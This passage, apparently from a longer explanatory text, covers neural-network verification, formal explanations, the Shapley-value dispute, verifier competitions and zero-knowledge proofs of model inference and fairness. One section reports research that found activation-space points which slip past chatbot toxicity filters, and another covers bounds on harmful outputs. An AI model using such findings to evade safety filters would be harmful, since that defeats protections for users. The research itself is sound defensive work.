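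Testing all the inputs in parallel, each on its own, would be quicker still, but it can give wrong answers. Suppose A's figures may each move by up to 0.3. Either one can move without costing A the loan, since the surplus stays at 0.5 or more. If both move, income can fall to 0.6 and debt rise to 0.4, and the lender refuses. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) avoids this mistake by using straight-line bounds of the kind that verifiers compute. The bounds give the most that each input could contribute towards reversing the decision, and the program frees a batch of inputs only if their combined contributions are too small to reverse it. The method produced the first explanations of this kind for a ResNet, a widely used type of image network, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. The explanations are sufficient, but they may include pixels that an exact verifier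 could have freed, because the bounds are approximate.

### The dispute over Shapley values

Most people who want to know which inputs mattered use attribution, which divides the credit for one output among the inputs. The best-known method uses Shapley values, developed in 1950s game theory to divide a group's winnings among its members. The software package SHAP estimates these values for machine learning models.

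Calculating Shapley values involves learning an applicant's inputs one at a time. Before any are known, the best guess at the output is the average over all possible applicants. Each new input shifts that average, and that shift is the input's credit. An input's Shapley value is its average credit over every possible order of the inputs. The values add up to the difference between the actual output and the overall average.

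Marques-Silva and Huang argued that these scores can mislead people about a decision. The published version of their paper, *Explainability is Not a Game*, uses the example of a hypothetical college that predicts how many extracurricular activities a student does. The prediction is 1 for any honours student. Among the others, it is 7 for arts students from urban households, 4 for other arts students and 0 for everyone else. For an honours student from an urban household who studies sciences, honours status is the only sufficient reason for the prediction of 1, and the only contrastive explanation. Household and field of study are irrelevant in the technical sense that they appear in no sufficient reason.

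If all 12 types of student are equally likely, the Shapley value of honours status is 0. Household gets 1/12 and field of study gets −1/2. The zero comes from credits that cancel out:

- In two of the six orders, honours status comes first and lowers the average from 17/12 to 1, a change of −5/12.
- In one order it comes after household alone and lowers the average from 5/3 to 1, a change of −2/3.
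- In the other three, the field is already known and honours status raises the average from 1/2 to 1, a change of +1/2.

The total is 2 × (−5/12) − 2/3 + 3 × 1/2 = 0.

Marques-Silva and Huang chose the numbers to produce this result, so the example doesn't show how common the problem is. They also checked all 65,534 non-constant yes-or-no functions of four yes-or-no inputs. In 62 percent of the functions, an irrelevant input had a larger score, ignoring signs, than a relevant one for at least one decision. This happened in about 10 percent of individual decisions. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, found the same problem for 19.7 percent of the possible inputs to a published decision tree for medical diagnosis, and 16.8 percent for another that judges whether fruit is ripe.

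A defender can reply that the scores were never meant to measure relevance to a single decision. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) states that the usual version guarantees a score of zero for an input that never changes the output for anyone. Household and field do change the output for students outside the honours programme, so their scores don't violate this guarantee. Huang and Marques-Silva considered the reply that the two measures are simply different, and answered that an irrelevant input should get no importance because changing it is never necessary to reverse the decision.

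Applicant B's case gives the defenders some support. If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, and all combinations of income and debt are equally likely, B's income gets a Shapley value of −0.2225 and B's debt gets −0.0225. Debt is irrelevant to B's refusal in the technical sense, so the critics would want its score to be zero. Yet paying off the debt cuts the rise in income that B needs for approval from 0.6 to 0.1. The critics miss this because they count how many inputs change but ignore how far. The college example is harder to defend, because no change of household or field makes the prediction any easier to reverse.

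The scores also come in several versions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes scores based on forcing an input to take a value from scores based on observing that value, and recommends that researchers state which they compute. The two versions give different scores when inputs are correlated. In the college example the inputs are independent, so switching versions would not help.

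The critics now locate the fault in the quantity being divided, usually the average output, rather than in Shapley's method of division (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, *On Correcting SHAP Scores*, 2024). If that quantity were instead 1 as soon as the known inputs guarantee the decision, and 0 until then, honours status would get a score of 1 and the other two inputs 0. But *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that deciding whether an input is relevant is already NP-hard (at least as hard as the NP-complete problems) for very simple classifiers, so any score that is zero exactly for the irrelevant inputs must be hard to compute too. In a July 2026 talk, *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Marques-Silva presented a corrected score called nuSHAP.

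### Long reasons and applicants who do not exist

Sufficient reasons avoid the cancelling credits, but they can be too long to be useful. In one of Ignatiev and colleagues' datasets, each case had 25 inputs and the average reason contained 20 of them. A letter listing 20 figures that together guaranteed a refusal would be accurate, but it would not be the concise account the EU judges asked for. A contrastive explanation may be shorter, as it is for A. Some researchers also shorten sufficient reasons by accepting a high probability instead of a guarantee, but this gives up their main advantage over Anchors.

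Part of an explanation's length comes from ruling out combinations of inputs that never occur. A's income of 0.9 isn't a sufficient reason for approval, because the lender would refuse someone with that income and a debt of 0.7. If nobody who earns that much ever owes more than 0.6, A's income is enough in practice, and the explanation mentions debt only to rule out applicants who don't exist. Someone who knows this can add it to the precondition, and the verifier will then ignore the impossible cases. This is easy with two inputs, but it is much harder to specify which combinations of pixels could be a photograph.

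The limit on changes in VeriX is a partial answer, since images close to a real one are more likely to be realistic. But the explanation then depends on the limit. Wu and colleagues found that, for one image of a zero, a limit of 1 percent left every pixel free and the explanation empty. B's explanation is also empty with any limit below 0.3, because the lender refuses even if both figures move as far as the limit allows in B's favour. A small limit suits a camera on an aircraft, where the worry is noise or a change in the light, but B is asking about larger changes.

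## How large a network can be checked this way, and what does a proof leave out?

The lender's network has two units and each aircraft network has 300. Networks in everyday use are often far larger. The best evidence of verifiers' progress comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition in which the organisers run every verifier on the same questions.

### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

Each question consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A verifier gets 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and none for giving up. A wrong answer loses 150 points, so guessing raises the expected score only if the guess is more than 93.75 percent likely to be right.

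The 2025 competition had 16 sets of questions in its regular track and nine in an extended track. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, decided 2,575 questions in the regular track, giving proofs for 1,493 and counterexamples for the other 1,082. That was about 95 percent of the questions, but 1,080 of them came from a single set about very small networks. The organisers therefore gave every set equal weight in the final score.

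The next competition took place in July 2026, with 24 regular sets and 3,373 questions. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that alpha-beta-CROWN won again, deciding 3,164 questions with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, decided 3,108. Its two developers built it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant.

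In the winner's 2025 results on five of the sets, a network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to check. Parameters here are the numbers set during training, mostly weights.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
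| Photo classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

VGGNet16, an image classifier, is about 2,000 times as large as the vision transformers, yet the verifier decided every question about it. Some of those questions let only one pixel change, though others let every pixel change. The vision transformers had two or three layers and classified only about 60 percent of images correctly. Their questions let every pixel change by 1/255 of the brightness range. The people who set these questions had removed images that were easy to verify or easy to attack, so the 75 failures don't mean that verification fails on three in eight images in general.

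### Why size is a poor guide

A verifier's work depends heavily on how many units are unstable, meaning not fixed as on or off. Relusplitter, one set of questions for verifiers, uses networks that have been rewritten to have more unstable units while computing the same outputs, which makes them harder to verify.

The same trick works on the loan network. Under the regulator's first rule the surplus s lies between 0.4 and 1, so h1 is always on and equals s. For these applicants it could also be written as

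h1 = 0.65 + max(0, s − 0.65) − max(0, 0.65 − s)

Every applicant the rule covers gets the same score as before, but two unstable units have replaced one stable unit. Each needs a straight-line approximation, and even with the best choice of slopes, the lower bound on the score falls from 0.4 to about 0.296, just below the pass mark of 0.3. The verifier can therefore no longer prove the rule without splitting into cases.

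Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but the results so far are modest. The 2026 competition included networks trained this way to classify small photographs. One was right on 83.5 percent of test images, and the verifier could prove that it would stay right on 66.0 percent if each pixel changed by up to 2/255. For a similar network trained for changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 percent. Across six such networks, alpha-beta-CROWN failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 questions within 1,000 seconds each.

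### Wrong proofs and rounding errors

Some verifiers in the competitions gave wrong answers. The 2025 organisers included 50 questions that each had a counterexample, hidden where ordinary attacks would probably miss it. Alpha-beta-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but CORA wrongly reported proofs for 18 of the questions and NeuralSAT for 12.

Kaulen and colleagues published two sets of scores because they could not always confirm a counterexample by running it again. The same input sometimes gave a slightly different output on different hardware, enough to turn a violation into a pass. Under the strict count, a counterexample had to break the rule on the organisers' own machine. CORA had 2 wrong answers under this count, and NeuralSAT had 5. When the organisers allowed a tolerance of one millionth, the totals rose by 18 and 12, to 20 and 17, so they had apparently credited all 30 false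 proofs as correct under the strict count. Alpha-beta-CROWN had no wrong answers under either count.

The cause is rounding, because a computer stores most decimal fractions only approximately. Suppose the lender's rule is that everyone with a surplus of at least 0.3 gets a loan. An applicant with an income of 0.7 and a debt of 0.4 has a surplus of exactly 0.3 and should get the loan. In standard double-precision arithmetic, however, 0.7 − 0.4 comes out as 0.29999999999999993, so the program refuses. The program therefore breaks a rule that its formulas satisfy.

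For 2026 the organisers fixed the software used to check counterexamples and required the input to meet the precondition exactly. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than one ten-thousandth, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the counterexample no longer counts against a tool that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this is a compromise, because the reference calculation is rounded too.

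Their 2026 table of errors lists 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum, and 1 for alpha-beta-CROWN. These figures combine wrong answers with missing counterexamples, so they aren't counts of false proofs. A new tool, Agate, had 955, which its developer attributed partly to a last-minute bug in how it wrote out counterexamples.

The leading verifiers are reliable enough to be useful, but a regulator shouldn't accept a claim of proof from just any tool. Running a second, independently written verifier would help. Having the verifier write out its proof, so that a much simpler program can check every step, would be better. The competition's organisers want to require this eventually.

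### Why transformers are hard

Language models are transformers, networks built around a step called attention. For each word, the network calculates a score for every word it can look at, then uses the scores to take a weighted average of information from those words. A formula called softmax turns the scores into weights:

weight of word j = exp(score j) / (sum of exp(score) over all the words)

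The weights always add up to 1, and changing one score changes all of them. Simple bounds leave out this connection. With two words whose scores each lie between −1 and 1, each weight can be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.88. The two lower bounds add up to 0.24, although the actual weights always add up to 1. The loan network had the same problem when the interval bounds combined two different applicants. In a transformer, the error passes through many layers.

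Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, found the exact lowest value of the weighted average when each score has its own range. If the other scores stay fixed, raising one score always pulls the average towards that word's value, so the average is lowest when every score is at one end of its range. Words with low values should get their highest scores, and words with high values their lowest. After sorting the words by value, a program only has to find where to switch from highest scores to lowest. For 49 words, this leaves 50 candidates to check instead of 2^49, about 560 trillion.

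They tested the method on small attention networks that treat patches of an image as words. One network distinguished handwritten zeros from ones using 16 patches. When each pixel could change by up to 0.03, a standard method proved robustness for 20.3 percent of the images that the network classified correctly, and the new method did so for 77.8 percent. With all ten digits, the new method proved robustness for only 1.2 percent. The bound is exact only for the softmax step, and it assumes that each score varies separately within its own range. If the scores always rise and fall together, a tighter bound is possible. The rest of the network still needs approximations.

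### Sentences have no natural neighbourhood

Even an exact verifier would need a precondition specifying which inputs the proof covers. For images, a reasonable one is that every pixel stays within 1/255 of its original value, since nobody would notice the change. A similar limit on the number of changed words wouldn't work for text, because adding "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning, while a paraphrase can change every word and preserve it.

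Listing all texts up to some length doesn't work either. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments, there are about 10^47 texts of just ten items. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, point out that a verifier which can only run the model might have to try all of them. They propose approximating a one-layer transformer (current language models have dozens of layers) with a weighted automaton, a simpler machine that computer scientists know how to analyse. A statistical test then checks, at a chosen level of confidence, whether the two produce texts with nearly the same probabilities.

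Another approach is to define the neighbourhood inside a network. The sentence classifiers in the table work on lists of 30 numbers that a language model produces from sentences. Researchers rewrote each sentence in ways meant to keep its meaning, converted the versions to numbers and drew the smallest box around them. The verifier then checked whether the classifier gave the right answer throughout the box. It found counterexamples in 647 of 1,080 boxes. Such a proof covers the small classifier but not the language model that produced the numbers.

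In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to the filters that companies use to block harmful requests to chatbots. They trained three filters on toxic text, using the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and examined only the last step, which turns the final activations into a score. They drew boxes around the activations of 10,000 toxic texts. The last step is a weighted sum followed by a function that always rises, so the lowest score in a box is at one corner, and a program can find it immediately with the same calculation as trying the lowest income with the highest debt.

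Every arrangement of boxes the researchers tried contained a point that the filter would let through. It is unclear whether this reveals a danger to users, because the researchers could not turn such a point back into text, and a box around scattered points includes corners that may not match any real text. The boxes also left out a lot of toxic text. In a test with 100 new toxic examples, a single box for the Llama filter contained only 23.

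Kezins and colleagues also fitted bell-shaped probability distributions to the same activations, which avoids the empty corners. At the best threshold, they reported certified coverage of 90 percent for the GPT-2 filter, 80 percent for Llama and 55 percent for BERT. These guarantees apply to activations drawn from the fitted distributions, but an attacker's inputs need not follow those distributions.

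### Guarantees from sampling

Statistical methods can handle larger networks because they only need to run the network many times. The best-known of them is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) developed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. It replaces a classifier with a new one that adds random noise to the input many times and returns the most common answer. If the original classifier gives that answer with probability p, the new classifier's answer cannot change for any input within a distance of

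σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the size of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the distance is about 0.32.

Because p must be estimated from samples, the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence, such as 99.9 percent. It also applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original. Cohen and colleagues achieved a certified accuracy of 49 percent at a distance of 0.5 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the numbers in an image. If the changes are spread evenly over all 150,528 numbers, a distance of 0.5 allows each to change by only about a third of 1/255.

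*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) studies the probability that a language model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. Language models usually choose each word at random according to calculated probabilities, so the same prompt can produce many answers. If 1,000 sampled answers are all harmless, a standard formula gives 99 percent confidence that the probability of harm is below 0.53 percent. A service that answered this prompt a million times could still produce more than 5,000 harmful answers.

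Nazeri and colleagues' main method instead searches for harmful answers and adds up their exact probabilities. If the first word of a harmful opening has probability 0.01, and the second has probability 0.1 given the first, the model produces that opening with probability 0.001. Any answer that begins this way counts as harmful, whatever follows. The true probability of harm is at least the total found, even if the search misses most harmful answers. The method can therefore prove that a model is unsafe on a prompt, but not that it is safe. A separate classifier or human judge decides which answers are harmful.

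### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

A verifier normally treats weights as arbitrary numbers. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) asked whether knowing how a network works could shorten a proof. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest number in a short list and set out to prove lower bounds on how often each was right.

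The simplest proof runs the network on every possible list. Four numbers from 0 to 63 give about 16.8 million lists, and each extra number multiplies this by 64. But these networks simply gave most attention to the largest number and then copied it to the output. A proof can check these two facts from the weights and bound the error that the rest of the network could cause, without running the network on every list.

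Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the network, and that a more faithful account of its workings gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was small errors with no apparent pattern. Each is harmless, but a short proof has to allow for the worst case of all of them at once. Large networks probably contain many more of these errors.

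### "Treat applicants fairly" as a formula

Suppose a regulator tells the lender to treat applicants fairly. There are several ways to turn that into a specification.

One fairness rule is individual fairness, which the loan network trivially satisfies. Another requires the lender to approve the same share of each group. The network breaks this rule if, say, 60 percent of applicants in one group have a surplus of at least 0.3 but only 30 percent in another do. Giving the second group a lower pass mark could equalise the approval rates, but then two people with the same finances could get different decisions. A proof that a network follows either rule would be correct, and the lender could truthfully advertise it as a proof of fairness.

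Whether the network meets the rule about equal shares also depends on who applies. A proof based on this year's applicants might not hold next year, even if the network stays the same.

Better specification languages help with part of this. The competition's original file format could not directly express rules that compare two runs of a network, such as individual fairness and monotonicity, but the 2026 version can. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that verification has a formal language for stating rules, while the methods for training networks to obey them do not. A developer could therefore train a network for one version of a rule and verify another. Even with a better language, the regulator or a legislature would still have to choose between the two kinds of fairness.

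### The debate over Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending proofs from a network's outputs to their consequences in the world. The approach combines a world model that describes how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof people can audit. For a medical system, the specification could cover what happens to patients, not just what the system recommends.

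Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that such a proof is about symbols in a model, and the real world may behave differently. For example, proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless would require a model of its effects on the human body far more accurate than any that exists. Even a good model needs accurate measurements of the actual situation. Someone would also have to inspect the physical machine to confirm that it is running the system the proof describes.

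Nora Ammann, another co-author of the original proposal, answered Dickson and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Supporters of the programme want guarantees relative to an explicit model, which other people can inspect and challenge, and do not promise certainty about the world. Engineers already rely on imperfect models of bridges and aircraft, and can allow for what they don't know by using cautious ranges instead of exact values.

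The reply to Dickson's objection is convincing for systems with a narrow job and well-understood physics, such as a power grid controller. It is much weaker for a general-purpose assistant, the kind of system that worries people most, because the world model would have to cover how millions of users react.

### Checking what a model produces

Sometimes people can check a model's work instead of proving something about the model itself. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project with the company's partner Theorem. Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, and a computer can check every step. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs that made the property false. Such work used to be very slow. Experts spent 20 person-years verifying a single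 operating system kernel, seL4.

The checker rejects a bad proof whoever wrote it, so it doesn't matter here whether Claude is reliable or what its activations mean. Ordinary software is also easier to specify than a conversation. For example, "the program never reads memory it shouldn't" is a useful rule for almost any library. These proofs have limits too. The ones for a RISC-V computer chip library cover only single-threaded test programs and inputs up to a set size.

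A lender could use a language model in the same way. The model would write a short scoring program and a proof that the program obeys the regulator's rules, rather than judge each applicant itself. The regulator would then check the program and the proof, but would still have to decide which rules to require.

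## Can a company prove that it followed its rule without revealing its model?

The verifiers described so far have to read a network's weights, which a lender may not want to share. Even a regulator that has read and approved the weights can't tell whether the lender used that network on B's application. To solve both problems, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Accountable Algorithms* that the decision-maker commit to its rule in advance and later prove that this rule produced each decision. They called the goal procedural regularity, meaning that decisions follow "an announced set of rules consistently applied in each case".

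Their main example was the lottery through which the US State Department grants 50,000 immigrant visas a year. Some applicants suspected favouritism, and programming errors led the department to initially report wrong results in the 2012 lottery. Publishing the software would not have settled the matter, because the program took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could rerun the draw and get the same winners. Some applicants also wanted to keep their applications private, and publishing them would have exposed those people.

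### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A cryptographic commitment lets a company commit to a file without revealing it. A program computes a short string of characters from the file and a long random number, called the opening key, and the company publishes the string. In practice, nobody can work out the file from the string, and the company cannot later produce a different file that matches it. If the company reveals the file and the key, anyone can repeat the calculation and compare the result with the published string. The random number matters when the file is easy to guess. The loan network's weights are all 1 or −1, so without the random number an outsider could try likely combinations until one produced the published string.

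While the envelope stays sealed, the company might have put nonsense in it, or might be using some other network. A zero-knowledge proof addresses both problems. Suppose Ann wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls, one red and one green, differ in colour. The friend puts them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again, and Ann tells him whether he swapped them. They repeat this twenty times. If the balls were the same colour, she would have to guess, and would get all twenty rounds right only about once in a million attempts. The friend is convinced that the balls differ, but still doesn't know which is red. Cryptographic proofs also rely on random questions that a cheat would almost certainly get wrong.

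Kroll and colleagues combined cryptographic commitments with zero-knowledge proofs. The decision-maker commits separately to the rule, the inputs and the outcome. A zero-knowledge proof then shows that applying the rule to the inputs gives the outcome.

### Proving B's refusal, step by step

For the loan network, the procedure could run like this:

1. The lender commits to the six weights, the constant and the pass mark, and publishes the commitment with a date. The layout of the network (two inputs and two units) is public.
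2. B applies with an income of 0.2 and a debt of 0.5. The lender commits to these figures and gives B the opening key, so that B can check them.
3. The lender runs the network, which gives a score of 0, and refuses the loan.
4. The lender's computer produces a proof of one statement: the lender knows weights that match the published commitment, and with B's figures those weights lead to a refusal.
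5. B, or a regulator, runs a checking program on the commitments, the decision and the proof. The program accepts or rejects.
6. If B goes to court, a judge can order the lender to open the first commitment and can compare the weights with it.

The proof shows B only that the lender applied the network it had committed to, so B still doesn't know why that network produced a refusal. In a case like CK's, a judge may have to read a trade secret on the customer's behalf. Such a proof would let the customer check for herself that the rule given to the judge is the one that produced her score.

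### Turning the network into equations

Proof systems work with whole numbers that wrap round at a large prime, like hours on a clock. The lender can multiply every figure by 10 to get whole numbers, so that B's income is 2, B's debt is 5 and the pass mark is 3. Suppose the prime is 101 (real systems use primes in the billions or far larger). B's surplus, 2 − 5 = −3, then becomes −3 + 101 = 98.

Addition and multiplication carry over directly as equations. The step max(0, t) does not, because on a clock nothing marks 98 as negative. Instead, the lender supplies the activation h and proves three things about it:

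h ≥ 0

h − t ≥ 0

h × (h − t) = 0

The last condition forces h to be either 0 or t, and the first two require it to be the larger of the two. For B, t is −3, h is 0 and h − t is 3, so all three conditions hold. If the lender entered −3 for h, the last condition would still hold but the first would fail.

To show that a number is not negative, the lender can write it in binary and prove that each digit b is 0 or 1, using the equation b × b = b. Four binary digits are enough for this network because they cover 0 to 15, whereas writing 98 takes seven. A single max needs eight digit equations, plus a few to link them, while the subtraction i − d needs only one equation.

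Earlier systems worked this way or replaced the awkward function with a polynomial, according to *TeleSparse* (2025). Newer ones use a lookup table. For the loan network, the table would list the 26 permitted pairs of total and activation, from (−15, 0) to (10, 10), and the lender would prove that (−3, 0) is among them. The same method handles the exponentials in a language model's softmax, but the number of lookups becomes very large. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports about 700 billion for one text of 16,384 tokens (words or word fragments) in a model with 32 billion parameters.

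Sums of products are much easier to check. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the sumcheck protocol, which checks a sum of 2^n terms in n short rounds, so 1,024 terms take ten rounds. In each round, the company sends a polynomial and the checker replies with a random number. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so a false one will almost certainly fail a check at a random point. In practice, a hash of the company's earlier messages supplies the random numbers, so B can check the finished proof months later without contacting the company.

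Producing a proof still takes the company a lot of computation, because it has to account for every intermediate value in arithmetic that AI chips were not built for. Solberg found that producing a proof took 41 to 50 times as long as running the calculation itself.

### From GPT-2 to 400 billion parameters

In 2024 a system called zkLLM needed 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) objects that zkLLM covered only some components of the calculation. zkLLM's successor, *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), took 21.8 seconds on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, but *DeepProve* describes it as a partial implementation for a single token.

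DeepProve's proof covers every token of an answer. Gailly and colleagues reported that it proved 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for the 270-million-parameter Gemma 3, and that checking a proof took 1 to 3.7 seconds. Proving is much slower per token for short texts. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that DeepProve took 104 seconds for 16 tokens on the smallest GPT-2. Most of that time seems to be fixed overhead, since going from 4 tokens to 32 made proving take only about 1.8 times as long.

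For larger models, Xia and colleagues and Solberg give these figures (one MiB is about 1.05 MB):

| System | Parameters | Tokens proved per second | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | 2.6 | under 0.2 MB |
| Attestable (2026, from a vendor's blog post) | 31 billion | 53 | 4.4 to 7.9 MiB |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | 44 | 134.8 MiB |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400.7 billion | 111 | 18.8 MB |

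The speeds are only roughly comparable, because the systems ran on different hardware and prove different things. Sable covers a whole reply, including random choices of words, but it is not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model's weights, and intends the system for models whose weights are already public. FlashProve, which Anthropic built, hides the weights. By default, each proof covers a text of 1,024 tokens and checks only the next token, so proving takes about nine seconds per checked token. FlashProve also doesn't check random choices of words, and it can't detect when the company has cut a reply short.

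Both systems' proofs apply to a rounded, whole-number version of the model, because ordinary arithmetic on AI chips can give slightly different results from one run to the next. Sable's rounded version chose the same next token as the original in 86.3 percent of positions. A company therefore has to serve customers the rounded version if it wants its proofs to apply to the model they use.

Spot checks take far less computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which a company commits to all the activations, then reveals only those along a path through the network, with the weights involved. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM's proof took 388 seconds. But cheating elsewhere in the network can go unnoticed, and the company must reveal some of its weights.

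### Proving that a secret network is fair

A company can also prove more than correct execution. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) gives each applicant a personal certificate of individual fairness, which is a distance. Anyone whose other figures lie within that distance of the applicant's gets the same decision, whatever their sex or other protected attribute. If the loan network also had an input for sex and ignored it, B's certificate could be as high as 0.42, because the nearest applicant who gets a loan has an income of 0.5 and a debt of 0.2, at a straight-line distance of √(0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.42 from B.

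FairProof searches outwards from the applicant for the nearest point where the decision changes, and proves each step of the search. To save time, it may underestimate the distance to that point, but it never overestimates it. On German credit data, a certificate took 1.17 minutes on average to produce and was 43.5 KB in size. The networks were tiny, with two hidden layers of, for example, eight and two units. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not work for very large networks.

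*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) proves straight-line bounds, the kind used in the hand proof of the regulator's first rule, for networks of up to 2.9 million parameters. Its system, PANDA, finds the lines by ordinary means and proves only that they are valid. For the line above h2, the lender would show that it meets the graph at both ends, which is enough because the graph bends upwards. The regulator would learn that the rule holds without seeing any of the model's weights. On the largest networks, proving robustness around one input took under six minutes, and checking the proof took 10 to 14 seconds. These times are for a version without the zero-knowledge masking, which Zhong and colleagues expect to add only a small constant factor. The guarantee covers the rounded network, and they tested the effect of rounding only by experiment.

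To prove fairness across a whole population, *FairZK* (2025) uses the model's weights and summary information about applicants. It proved a fairness bound for a network with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds.

### Proving that an explanation was computed honestly

A bank that refuses a loan has a motive to give an explanation nobody can contest. It might compute the explanation from a different network, or try many settings and keep the result that looks most innocent. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) prevents both for LIME, a popular attribution method. LIME generates made-up applicants similar to the real one, runs the network on them and fits a simple weighted sum to the decisions. The largest weights in that sum are the explanation.

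In ExpProof, the bank first commits to its network and either commits to the settings or publishes them. The customer sends a random number, which the bank combines with one it has already committed to, so neither side can choose the invented applicants. The proof covers the network's decisions on these applicants and the quality of the fit. With 300 invented applicants and a network of two layers of 16 units, producing a proof took at most about a minute and a half, and checking it took 0.12 seconds. The proof was 13 KB.

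An explanation can be computed correctly and still be useless. Suppose the invented applicants all have incomes and debts within 0.2 of B's. Their surplus is at most 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, so the lender would refuse all of them, and LIME would give both income and debt a weight of zero. The proof would still confirm that these weights were computed correctly. A variant of ExpProof first looks for a nearby applicant who gets the opposite decision, then explains the network around that applicant, where both income and debt matter. Each proof with this variant took nearly five minutes.

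Yadav and colleagues also acknowledge that a bank could train a network to make biased decisions while LIME's explanations of it look harmless. ExpProof would certify those explanations too.

### A discriminatory rule that passes every check

Suppose the lender adds an input for sex and subtracts 0.2 from every woman's score. A man and a woman each have a surplus of 0.4. He scores 0.4 and gets the loan, while she scores 0.2 and doesn't. If the lender commits to this network and uses it for everyone, every proof of correct execution will still be valid. The woman learns only that the lender treated her like any other woman with her figures. A published rule would have been better for her, because anyone could have read the penalty in it.

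Kroll and colleagues said that procedural regularity does not make a rule lawful or wise. They suggested adding proofs of particular properties, such as individual fairness between men and women. Someone would have to require that test. The lender in this example would fail it, but could pass by using a proxy for sex instead.

A correct proof can also rest on false data. If B's real income is 0.8 but the lender's file has 0.2, the proof will show that 0.2 leads to refusal, although B should have got the loan. B can spot this mistake after opening the commitment to the inputs, but may have no way to check a figure that the lender bought from a data broker. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) links outside data to a proof of their origin. This stops a company from inventing a reply from a data source, but the source may still be wrong. In the visa lottery, officials could enter invented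 applicants and give their winning places to people they favoured. Kroll and colleagues noted that proving nobody has done this is technically difficult.

The lender also chooses which network to commit to, and when. A corrupt tax authority could pick its targets first and then write an audit rule that selects them, so Kroll and colleagues wanted commitments published long before any decisions. They also suggested an oversight body could approve the rule in advance. A lender that retrains its network every month needs a new commitment each time, so a regulator would have to make sure only one was in force and ask what had changed.

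### Use so far

The 2026 survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* calls systems such as DeepProve "early-stage infrastructure". Lagrange Labs, the company behind DeepProve, claims more than 12 million proofs, but we can't tell from that total how many concerned decisions about people. The FairProof and ExpProof experiments used public research datasets, and applicants like B do not seem to be receiving such proofs yet. A minute and a half of computing per refusal probably doesn't deter lenders whose networks are the size ExpProof handles. Neither the judgment in CK's case nor Article 86 requires lenders to provide a proof.

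## How are the features that a network has learned made visible?

Every proof described so far starts from a rule that somebody thought of. Before writing such a rule, an auditor has to find out which features the network detects. The oldest method is to search for inputs that maximize a single unit's activation.

### Inputs that excite a unit

A researcher can run a large collection of photographs through an image network, record one unit's activation for each, and look at the photographs with the highest values. If they all show dogs' ears, the unit is probably related to dogs' ears. But the photographs also contain fur, and perhaps grass, so the researcher can't tell from them whether the ears or something else raised the activation.

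Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, constructed the input instead of choosing it from a collection. Their method, activation maximisation, looks for the input x that makes

a(x) − R(x)

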